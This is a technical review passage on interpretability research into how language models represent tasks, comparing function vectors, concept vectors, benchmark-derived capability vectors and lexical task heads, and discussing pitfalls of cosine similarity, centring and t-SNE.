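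The system relies heavily on its classifier to choose vectors. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing them by their similarity to the model's state for the new question. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect selector. On Llama-3, the classifier scored 0.96, while none of the three similarity measures, including cosine similarity, scored above 0.28. The comparison puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage, because a state from a question alone and one from a prompt with 16 examples differ in much more than the task.

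### Building capability representations from benchmarks

*RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to assign a vector to each broad capability. To choose the capabilities, the researchers collected 13,427 papers about benchmarks, extracted 9,576 distinct concepts that the benchmarks were meant to test, and grouped these into 182 categories, such as "formal mathematical reasoning" and "causal reasoning and inference". They found enough text for 94 of the categories, with 44,387 items from 337 datasets in total. Each category draws on at least two benchmarks so that its vector doesn't just reflect the style of one dataset.

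To make a vector for category $t$, they run each text $x$ through a model and take the last token's state $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, after rescaling each entry to a common range across the whole collection. They average the states within each benchmark $b$ to get $\mu_b$, add up these averages over all the category's benchmarks, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\mu_b = \underset{x \in X_{t,b}}{\text{mean}}\; h_\ell(x), \qquad v_t = \frac{\sum_b \mu_b}{\left\lVert \sum_b \mu_b \right\rVert}$$

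Here $X_{t,b}$ is the set of texts for the category from benchmark $b$. A benchmark with 900 texts counts no more than one with 100, and the scaling leaves only the direction.

A task vector is taken from a point where the model has seen examples and is about to answer, whereas a category vector is the model's average state after reading test items. The category vector may therefore reflect the subject or wording of the questions more than what the model must do to answer them.

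The main check is whether vectors for the same category agree when they come from different benchmarks. Li and colleagues made two vectors for each of the 16 categories with the most sources, using separate benchmarks for each vector, and tried to match the pairs. With one benchmark per vector, the correct match ranked first 20.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With three benchmarks per vector, this rose to 33.9%, and matching improved for all 12 models as the number of benchmarks grew. Vectors for the same category therefore share something across datasets, but about two-thirds of the matches were wrong even with three benchmarks per vector.

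A second test checked whether a direction learned from some of a category's benchmarks could pick out texts from another benchmark in the same category. The average score was 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Summarisation scored 1.00, but formal deductive reasoning scored 0.57 and inducing abstract rules 0.51.

Some of the texts may be part of the problem. The sample item for deductive reasoning is a question about whether Rosalind Franklin contributed to work that led to whole genome sequencing, which mostly tests knowledge. The sample for algorithmic problem solving is the title of a research paper on choosing where to put transport hubs. Li and colleagues did audit the collection and removed 25 of the original 378 dataset-category pairings.

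One control replaces the model's states with counts of single words and two-word phrases, giving rarer ones more weight. With all 94 categories, matching by the model's states was correct 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the word counts and 1.0% for random groupings. Most of the agreement between benchmarks could therefore come from shared vocabulary. Maths questions contain numbers and medical questions contain disease names, whatever abilities they require.

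Li and colleagues also tested whether directions found from their data can change behaviour. They repeated two published steering experiments, replacing only the texts used to find the direction. For refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new directions produced the intended behaviour on 82–91% of prompts, compared with 99–100% for directions from the original data and at most 5% without steering. For false answers in Llama-2-7B-chat, the new direction had 78% of the original direction's effect across 817 questions.

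These are good results for the data, but both experiments contrast positive examples with negative ones, such as harmful requests with harmless ones. Neither uses the averaged category vectors, so neither shows that adding the vector for mathematical reasoning would make a model better at maths.

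## Whether the vector follows the task or its presentation

If a vector represents what a task demands, it should stay much the same when only the presentation changes. RepBench can't test this cleanly, because two benchmarks for the same category differ in their questions as well as their formats. Simple tasks allow a better test, because the presentation can change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. For example, a prompt can ask for antonyms using examples, a written instruction or multiple-choice questions, in English or French.

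### Instructions instead of examples

Todd's function vectors come from prompts with examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used 50 of Todd's tasks and had Llama-3.1-405B write many short and long instructions for each. For each model they tested, they kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged the heads' outputs as Todd and colleagues had.

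Scoring the heads by average indirect effect also requires uninformative prompts, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. They therefore replaced each instruction with one of three kinds of text that the model found about equally probable:

| Replacement | Example, for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | cabbage(path_info === |
| Text from Wikipedia | The adult cattle egret |
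| Instruction for another task | Provide the plural version |

All three led to similar rankings of the heads, so Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores and kept the top 20 heads.

Adding the resulting vector a third of the way through the layers raised average zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. So a vector can carry a task that the model read instructions for instead of inferring from examples. It doesn't capture the instructions' full effect, since the instructions themselves gave the two main instruction-tuned Llama models 83–85% accuracy.

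Instruction vectors worked much better in models with further training after pretraining. In the OLMo 2 family, they improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, while a final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. In three base models, however, a vector from the further-trained version worked almost as well as it did in the model it came from. Those base models could apparently use the vector, even though they didn't produce a good one from instructions. The same transfer had no effect on the Llama-3.2 models or slightly reduced their performance.

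Davidson and colleagues then added an instruction vector and an example vector at the same layer. In three of their four main models, this gave higher accuracy than adding either vector alone. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where this layer seems to have been a poor choice. They take the gain as evidence that the two vectors contain complementary information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models and settings, so part of the gain comes from the stronger intervention that two vectors produce.

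### Few shared heads

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't a coincidence, but most of the heads differ.

This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks, because Pham and colleagues found that quite different sets of heads can trigger the same task. Still, Davidson and colleagues used one ranking method throughout, and their rankings hardly changed between short and long instructions, so the switch from instructions to examples seems to matter.

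In a more direct test, Davidson and colleagues selected heads using one kind of prompt, either instructions or few-shot examples, and built vectors from those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Every mixed vector did worse than the ordinary ones, which use the same kind of prompt for both steps. Instruction heads with outputs from few-shot prompts mostly gave higher accuracy than example heads with outputs from instructions. They conclude that following instructions relies on heads that also play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

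They support the claimed asymmetry with the heads' causal scores, which are harder to compare and are weaker evidence than the accuracy of the mixed vectors. The top example heads scored 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top instruction heads, each measured on its own kind of prompt. Models may process instructions more diffusely, or any head may have a larger effect in a few-shot prompt. Instruction heads had 16–25% of the example heads' effect on few-shot prompts, while example heads had 28–50% of the instruction heads' effect on instructions, so the example heads carry over better on this measure.

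Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out a common representation. A search for heads that cause the right answer could miss heads that encode the task the same way in every prompt.

### Searching for heads that ignore the format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, searched for such heads directly. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tenses, plurals, a word's category (apple → fruit) and cause and effect (rain → wet). Each relation appeared in three formats:

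| Format | An antonym example | Examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | hot → cold | 5 |
| Open-ended, French or Spanish | chaud → froid | 5 |
| Multiple choice, English | spherical: (a) unconstitutional, (b) flat, (c) demand, (d) healthy → (b) | 3 |

They ran 50 prompts for each of the 7 × 3 combinations, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

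To find heads that encode the relation, they borrowed *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) from neuroscience. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output $v_i$ at the last token of every prompt $i$.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. This gives a similarity matrix, $S_{ij} = \cos(v_i, v_j)$.
3. Build a second matrix of the same size, the *design matrix*, where $D_{ij} = 1$ if prompts $i$ and $j$ share a relation and $D_{ij} = 0$ if they don't. The format plays no part in this.
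4. Compare the two matrices with Spearman's correlation, which ranks the entries of each matrix from lowest to highest and then correlates the ranks:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\left(\text{rank}(S_{ij}),\, \text{rank}(D_{ij})\right), \qquad i > j$$

The condition $i > j$ includes each pair only once. A high $\rho$ means the head's outputs are more alike for two prompts with the same relation than for two prompts with different relations. Because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the similarities, a head can have a high $\rho$ even if all its outputs are fairly alike.

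Take a toy case with four prompts, covering antonyms and plurals in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. There are six pairs, and the last two columns give the cosines for two heads:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation | Same format | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plural open, plural choice | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Antonym open, plural open | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
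| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Antonym choice, plural open | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Head A has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the "same relation" column and 0 with the "same format" column. These values are reversed for head B. The highest possible correlation here is 0.83, because a column of zeros and ones has many tied ranks and the cosines have none.

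Opiełka and colleagues ranked all heads by their score for "same relation" and summed the outputs of the top few to get a *concept vector*. They built function vectors the same way, from the heads with the highest average indirect effect, this time averaged over all three formats.

### The same relation in different formats

The function vectors clustered by prompt format. Two vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, including pairs for different relations. The mean for concept vectors was 0.55, so format still affected them, but less.

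Unsurprisingly, the concept vectors grouped by relation, because Opiełka and colleagues had selected the heads for that property, using the same prompts. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) uses the same kind of score and cautions that including several formats "does not prove format invariance or causal use". A head can score fairly high even if it represents English and French prompts similarly but multiple-choice prompts quite differently.

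The result for function vectors is more informative, because the way they were selected did not favour grouping by format. Multiple-choice prompts ask for a letter and open-ended prompts ask for a word, but this difference does not fully explain the grouping. When Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts to ask for the word itself, the function vectors from Llama-3.1-70B still grouped by format.

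Function vectors do contain information about the relation, however. Three heads were among the ten with the largest causal effect in every format. Their outputs grouped by relation within the multiple-choice prompts, but outputs for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between formats. The heads seem to encode something like "antonym, in a multiple-choice question", and cosine similarity doesn't detect a direction for "antonym" that the formats share.

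Function vectors and concept vectors also come from largely different heads, although these are at similar depths:

| Model | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 | Expected by chance among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The top 100 heads on each measure overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so heads that encode the relation are more likely than others to affect the answer. But the few highest-scoring heads on each measure are almost entirely different.

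Opiełka and colleagues tested whether patching within one format had favoured heads specific to that format. They recorded head outputs in one format and patched them into uninformative prompts in another. In all six combinations, the top five heads included at least one of the usual function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads.

Moving a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, while the reverse patch raised it by at most 0.02. So an output from one format can help in the other even when the two formats' outputs are nearly perpendicular. Perhaps a small shared component is enough, or the patch helps partly by removing the misleading signal from the uninformative examples.

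### How the format leaks into the answer

Steering shows what the format information does. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that gave three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two examples of translation into French, and then a new word. When the new word was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B normally favoured French, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet".

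They then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | sweet +56, fresh +16 | sweet +49, fresh +8 |
| Open-ended, French | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54, fresh +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

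The function vector from French prompts made the model start writing "sucré" or "doux", antonyms in the wrong language. The one from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that surrounds the answer letters. The concept vector favoured "sweet" whichever format it came from.

The language signal seems to be quite general. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the output towards French translations almost as strongly as those from French prompts. In the smaller models, neither had much of this effect.

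Across relations and models, function vectors steered more strongly when they came from the same format as the prompt, whereas concept vectors worked more evenly across formats. To measure this evenness, Opiełka and colleagues compared the model's predictions after adding a vector from another format with its predictions after adding one from the matching format:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(\cdot \mid v_{\text{other}}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid v_{\text{matching}})\,\right]$$

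The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models, especially when the other format was multiple choice. This measure favours weak vectors, though, because a vector that changed nothing would score a perfect zero. Weakness isn't the whole explanation, since the concept vector had a large effect in every row of the "salty" results. But Opiełka and colleagues tuned the number of heads and the steering strength on the antonym task, so this example may be more favourable than most.

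An earlier study by the same group, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found less consistency. Concept vectors from French prompts steered the model well on English prompts, but those from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The French vectors had an average similarity of about 0.8 to vectors from open-ended English prompts, and the multiple-choice vectors about 0.7. The later study used different ambiguous prompts and searched more widely for good settings, which may explain why multiple-choice vectors worked better there.

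Concept vectors are much worse than function vectors at getting a model to perform a task without examples. In the 2025 study, function vectors scored 58% in zero-shot prompts on Llama-3.1-70B, while concept vectors scored 2%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were about 50% and 14%. An ambiguous prompt already contains examples of the relation, so a concept vector only needs to strengthen an existing signal.

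A test in Spanish supports this reading. The ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translation into English, and Opiełka and colleagues added concept vectors from English antonym prompts. The vectors made the model more likely to answer with Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). It seems that the vectors supplied the antonym relation and the prompt determined the language.

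Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why models have both kinds of head. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it on to function-vector heads, much as Kharlapenko's detection features feed execution features. Or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that normally has little influence. Removing them and measuring how the function vector changes would help decide between these explanations.

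### Relations without a common vector

Some relations don't seem to have a format-independent vector. The 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues also tested "next" and "previous" in three settings. In one, the model continued a familiar list, as in "Monday → Tuesday". In the other two, it had to find the letter or word next to an asterisk in a jumbled row of symbols.

For antonyms, categories and translation, the best head scored 0.75 on the relation measure, close to the maximum of about 0.82 possible with those prompts because of tied ranks. For "next" and "previous", no head scored above 0.16, yet Llama-3.1-70B answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the others correctly. A model can therefore perform several versions of a relation even when this method finds no representation common to them.

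The study connects this with poor generalisation. Given a puzzle such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters rearranged and 0% with ten rearranged. This fits the idea that the model relies on memorised lists instead of a general notion of "next". But accuracy was low even with the normal alphabet, and the search would miss a representation that isn't a consistent direction.

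The concept score also depended on how many examples the model saw. With one example, the concept vectors grouped by surface features such as the format. With two, they shifted towards grouping by the relation, and the score and the accuracy both levelled off at around five examples. Some concept vectors grouped with the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer, so a model that represents a relation doesn't always apply it.

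### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, presented at ICML 2026, describes another kind of head that works across presentations. Zhuonan Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, L16H25 decodes to "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". When the task is to name the company that makes a product, the same head decodes to "companies".

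A head counts as a *lexical task head* for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list prepared for the task, which for antonyms includes "reverse" and "opposite". To count for a style of prompt, it has to pass this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. For each of 17 tasks, Yang and colleagues identified one set of heads using prompts with instructions and another using prompts with examples, including only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's heads were in both sets.

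That is much higher than the overlap Davidson and colleagues found for function-vector heads, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A head can qualify as lexical by naming the task in one prompt out of ten, and the number of heads that can qualify isn't fixed. Many instructions also already contain the word, so a head could qualify by copying "city". The few-shot results are more convincing because the model has to work out the description itself. The word lists are another subjective choice, although lists written by three other language models gave similar heads.

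Patching shows that these heads can affect the answer. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over instructions or few-shot prompts, scaled the averages by a chosen factor and patched them into zero-shot prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had got wrong. Averages from instructions and from few-shot prompts had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on naming capitals. The patch recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task, so the importance of naming the task varies widely.

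The lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were largely different from its top 20 function-vector heads. They also seem to depend less on further training. Base models had fewer of them for most tasks, but they were in largely the same locations as in the instruction-tuned versions and had comparable causal effects. Yang and colleagues didn't compare them with concept-vector heads. Both lexical task heads and concept-vector heads respond to the task across presentations, but lexical task heads can start a task from a zero-shot prompt, which concept vectors mostly can't.

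The heads also affected longer outputs. Yang and colleagues identified heads that decode to "Python" and strengthened them while the model was writing JavaScript. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, though in one published example it wrote the Python code inside JavaScript comments. At a higher strength, it just repeated "Python".

### Why the wording changes the accuracy

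Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms for the same set of words can differ by a factor of four depending on how the prompt asks for them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* attributes part of this variation to how strongly the lexical task heads respond. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads and produced larger outputs from them. When prompts included more examples, accuracy rose along with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs in 14 of the 17 tasks.

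To test cause and effect, Yang and colleagues took failed prompts and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some answers and led more of the later "retrieval" heads, whose outputs decode to the answer, to rank the right answer among their top words. A stronger task signal can therefore help. But the scaling can push the signal above its level in successful prompts, so the repair doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the original failure.

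A prompt can also activate the heads for a different task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea could be either its maker or its country. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for "company" and strengthened those for "country", compared with clear examples.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with pairs of numbers, where the intended rule was to pick the even one. With the examples "[2, 5] → 2, [3, 4] → 4", accuracy was 94%. Reversing the second pair to "[4, 3] → 4" reduced accuracy to 0% and made heads associated with "first" more active. Calling this a failure is a little harsh, because "pick the first number" fits the new examples just as well. The heads for the intended rule are also less clearly tied to it, since they decoded to words such as "pair"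 and "two", which describe any list of two numbers.

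## Whether similar vectors mean related tasks

The format of a prompt can make two function vectors similar even when their tasks differ, so a high cosine similarity is not by itself evidence that two tasks are related. Testing whether related tasks have more similar vectors requires a measure of relatedness that doesn't come from the vectors. Researchers have used category labels, people's judgements and tasks whose relations follow from arithmetic. The results are mixed, and none of these measures fully captures whether two tasks make the same demands on a model.

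### What all the vectors share

Vectors from few-shot prompts have a lot in common whatever the task, because every prompt contains a list of pairs and ends in an arrow. Write the vector for task $t$ as $v_t = c + s_t$, where $c$ is the same for every task and $s_t$ is specific to one. Suppose that $c$ has length 3, and that two tasks have specific parts of length 1, perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. The vectors could then be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and their cosine is

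$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{10}} = 0.9$$

The tasks share nothing specific, yet their vectors look almost the same. Other relations between the specific parts change the cosine surprisingly little:

| Task-specific parts | Cosine of the whole vectors | Cosine of the specific parts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.0 | 1 |
| Perpendicular | 0.9 | 0 |
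| Opposite | 0.8 | −1 |

Vectors with shorter perpendicular parts look even more alike. If those parts had length 0.5 instead of 1, the cosine would be 0.97. Two tasks that the model represents only weakly could therefore seem more closely related than two that it represents clearly.

The usual remedy is to average the vectors over many tasks and subtract the average from each one, which is called centring. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a formal basis for this. They trained small transformers on sequences that each followed one hidden rule, such as rolls of one die from a set of biased dice. On long sequences, their theory describes the state at position $t$ as a sum of three parts:

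$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state over all tasks, $\theta_z$ is the task vector for rule $z$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. In this account, a task vector is by definition a task's average state minus $\mu_t$. If every prompt ends in an arrow, the states also share $\nu_{s_t}$. The description fails for sequences that contain a long hidden string of balanced brackets, where no short summary of the earlier text is enough.

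Centring makes the vectors add up to zero, which shifts their cosines. If $K$ tasks have perpendicular task-specific parts of equal length, each pair has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ after centring. That is −0.06 for 18 tasks but −1 for two, so centring a single pair of vectors is useless. The result also depends on which tasks are in the set. If half of them are translation tasks, part of what translation tasks have in common is included in the average and subtracted.

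Even a perfectly centred vector can be misleading when the prompt is short. Yan and colleagues found that, on shorter sequences, the task part was an average of the known task vectors, weighted roughly by the probability of each task given the evidence so far. Two prompts from different tasks should therefore give similar vectors if they leave a model unsure between the same few tasks. Models trained on enough different rules represented rules outside the training data in directions nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors. In such a model, two closely related tasks could have a low cosine because one of them is new.

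Centring the activations does not change vectors that are differences of two means, because any constant offset cancels in the subtraction, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. But Nadaf's vectors still include the effect of having examples in the prompt, because one of the two means comes from zero-shot prompts, which have none. Subtracting the average vector across tasks from each task's vector would remove this effect.

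Other work suggests this is a practical problem. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* centres the data before measuring similarity, because a few dimensions can dominate the result while contributing little to behaviour. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a network that generates steering vectors. When the network also processed the prompt to be steered, vectors for different concepts were similar partly because the prompts shared templates and phrasing. The similarity was much weaker when the network processed only the steering instruction. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports the same problem for task vectors made by subtracting weights. The vectors for many unrelated tasks had high cosine similarity, and separating the groups required a different statistic.

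### Shuffled labels and t-SNE plots

Random vectors are a poor baseline for judging whether the cosine between two capability vectors is high. In a model with 4,096 numbers per state, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so almost any two vectors taken from the model will seem far more alike than chance would predict.

A better test keeps the real vectors and shuffles their labels. To test whether tasks in the same category have similar vectors, one calculates how much higher the average cosine is within categories than between them, then repeats the calculation about a thousand times, randomly reassigning the category names each time. Shuffling the names doesn't change the component the vectors share, so that component can't produce a positive result. If only a few of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the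 real one, the labels correspond to something in the vectors.

But vectors may be similar because their prompts share words rather than because the tasks are related. Suppose all the translation tasks have French words in their prompts and no other task does. Shuffling the labels then breaks up the French prompts along with the translation tasks, so the test can't separate the effect of translation from the effect of French words. Comparing tasks that use the same words, such as antonyms and synonyms of the same adjectives, avoids this problem.

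Many papers show their vectors in a t-SNE plot, which squeezes thousands of dimensions into two. The method first turns the distance between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ into a probability that $x_i$ would pick $x_j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

t-SNE then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities there, calculated with a slightly different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible. At a distance of $10\sigma_i$ the exponential is about $10^{-22}$, and at $20\sigma_i$ it is about $10^{-87}$. Both are effectively zero, so t-SNE separates the two clusters in either case, but almost nothing determines how far apart it puts them. The width $\sigma_i$ is also set separately for each point to give all points roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which makes tight and loose clusters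 look similar in size. A t-SNE plot can therefore suggest that vectors form groups, but a small gap between two groups is not evidence that their tasks are related.

### Category labels

For each task, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 task vectors from LLaMA 7B, using different examples and a different dummy query each time. In a t-SNE plot, each task's vectors formed their own cluster. They also compared the distances directly and found that vectors were closer together within a task than across tasks. A component common to all tasks can't explain this, because it makes every pair more alike. The examples and the dummy query therefore affect the vector less than the task does.

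This shows that the vectors are stable, but not that neighbouring tasks are related. As evidence that they are related, the paper reports that the vectors for tasks of the same category lie near each other, using four categories: algorithmic, translation, linguistic and factual knowledge. However, the categories also differ in their inputs. The algorithmic tasks use letters, the linguistic ones use everyday words such as "cat" and "happy", and the knowledge ones use names such as "France". Similar inputs might produce the same grouping even if the vectors contained no information about the kind of rule each task follows.

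Kang and colleagues fine-tuned function vectors for a much larger set of 118 relations. A plot of the vectors separated grammatical relations, such as adjective to comparative, from relations of meaning. But 79 of the 118 relations come from one dataset of abstract meaning relations, and 16 come from another that is entirely grammatical, so this separation may partly reflect differences between the datasets. The tuning procedure also builds in some similarity. Because the 79 relations have only 20–30 word pairs each, Kang and colleagues grouped them into ten broader types, extracted one starting vector per type, and tuned it separately for each relation. Their data would allow a cleaner test, because "opposite" appears in three of the datasets with different word pairs. If the vectors depend on the relation more than the dataset, its three vectors should be closer to each other than to those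 for other relations in their own datasets.

Category labels from outside machine learning make a stronger test, because nobody chose them with language models in mind. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) grouped 46 tasks by the human brain network that supports them: language, formal reasoning (including maths, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They compared the neurons (single units inside an MLP) that each task depends on.

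To find these neurons, they used pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation by the gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores. This estimates the effect of patching the neuron without running the model again for every one. They kept the top 0.1% for each task and measured the overlap between the sets $A$ and $B$ for two tasks as

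$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the sets of neurons for two tasks overlapped by an average of 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. A clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

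They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative prompt and tested the model on other tasks. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

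Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. But GPT-2 is a much weaker model overall, so the other domains might have been harder to separate because it represents word meanings less precisely. A more direct control measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, and neuron overlap still provided information about the domains beyond that similarity.

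This is probably the best evidence that something inside a model follows an independent grouping of tasks, but it concerns which parts a model uses, not how similar its vectors are. Two tasks can use the same parts in different ways. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* reports that different fact-recall tasks share many of their lexical task heads (a kind of attention head), while unrelated tasks often use different ones. But a shared head often produces a different output for each task, so comparing its outputs could make two tasks look unrelated.

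### Human judgements of similarity

People can judge how similar two relations are even when the words have nothing in common. For instance, they consider "black : white" to be more like "happy : sad" than like "happy : joyful". Kang and colleagues used such judgements from two earlier experiments with different word pairs and relations. They gave GPT-J each word pair followed by a blank, as in "tall : short :: :", added a function vector, and recorded the outputs of the attention heads in layer 13, just after the point where they had added it. They then correlated the dissimilarities between these outputs with the human ones:

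| Condition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 0.423 | 0.611 |
| With the original function vectors | 0.779 | 0.668 |
| With fine-tuned function vectors | 0.788 | 0.831 |

In the first experiment, nearly all the improvement came from the original vectors, and tuning added only 0.009. In the second, the original vectors helped a little and tuning added 0.163. Comparing the tuned vectors only with GPT-J without vectors would therefore greatly overstate the effect of tuning in the first experiment.

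These correlations compare the next layer's outputs after a vector has been added, not the vectors themselves. If each word pair received the vector for its own relation, as the procedure suggests, then two antonym pairs received the same vector, while pairs with different relations received different ones. Sharing a vector would itself make the outputs for the antonym pairs more alike. People also rate such pairs as similar, so the correlation would rise even if the vectors were arbitrary, as long as each relation had its own.

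One simple control would be to add a random vector of the right length for each relation, and another would be to correlate the human ratings with a table that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others. If either did about as well as the function vectors, the high correlations would mostly reflect the relation labels the experimenters supplied. The most informative part of the human data is how people rank *different* relations, such as whether they find "part of" closer to "member of" than to "opposite of". Using only those comparisons to calculate the correlation would avoid the problem.

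The tuning uses word pairs that people had already sorted by relation, and it makes the second word of each pair more likely after the first. This could raise the correlation by bringing the vector closer to what people mean by the relation. It could also raise the correlation by strengthening the vector's effect on the next layer, so that the relation influences the outputs more and the individual words influence them less. Only the first would mean that the tuned vector is a better representation. In either case, the tuned figures are weaker evidence about what GPT-J represents without tuning.

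### Tasks with a known structure

Some tasks can be compared numerically, without human raters. Adding 4, for example, is closer to adding 5 than to adding 9. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes two-layer transformers trained from scratch on such tasks. Given "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", the model has to infer that it should add 4. The task vectors for different amounts lay almost exactly on a line, and a vector between two others made the model add roughly an amount in between. In another task, the model continued points around a circle whose radius varied, and the vectors for different radii lay on a smooth two-dimensional surface.

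These vectors clearly reflect how the tasks are related, but cosine similarity could miss it. Suppose the vectors for adding 1 to 9 are evenly spaced along a line. Subtracting their mean puts the vector for 5 at zero, with 6 to 9 on one side and 1 to 4 on the other. "Add 6" and "add 9" then have a cosine of 1, while "add 6" and "add 4" have a cosine of −1, although 6 is closer to 4 than to 9. Straight-line distance gives the right order, and subtracting the mean doesn't change it. So a low cosine doesn't rule out a close relation either.

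The same paper shows that head outputs in a large model can be similar for reasons other than a shared task. Gemma-2-27B was given prompts asking for facts that depend on an unstated country, such as the capital of the country a city is in. At the last token, the outputs of one pair of heads were similar whenever the country was the same, whether the prompt gave a city or a university and whether it asked for a capital or a calling code. These outputs were more alike for two different tasks about Italy than for the same task about Italy and Spain. Averaging over many queries should remove most of this country information, but a vector from a single prompt can easily contain it.

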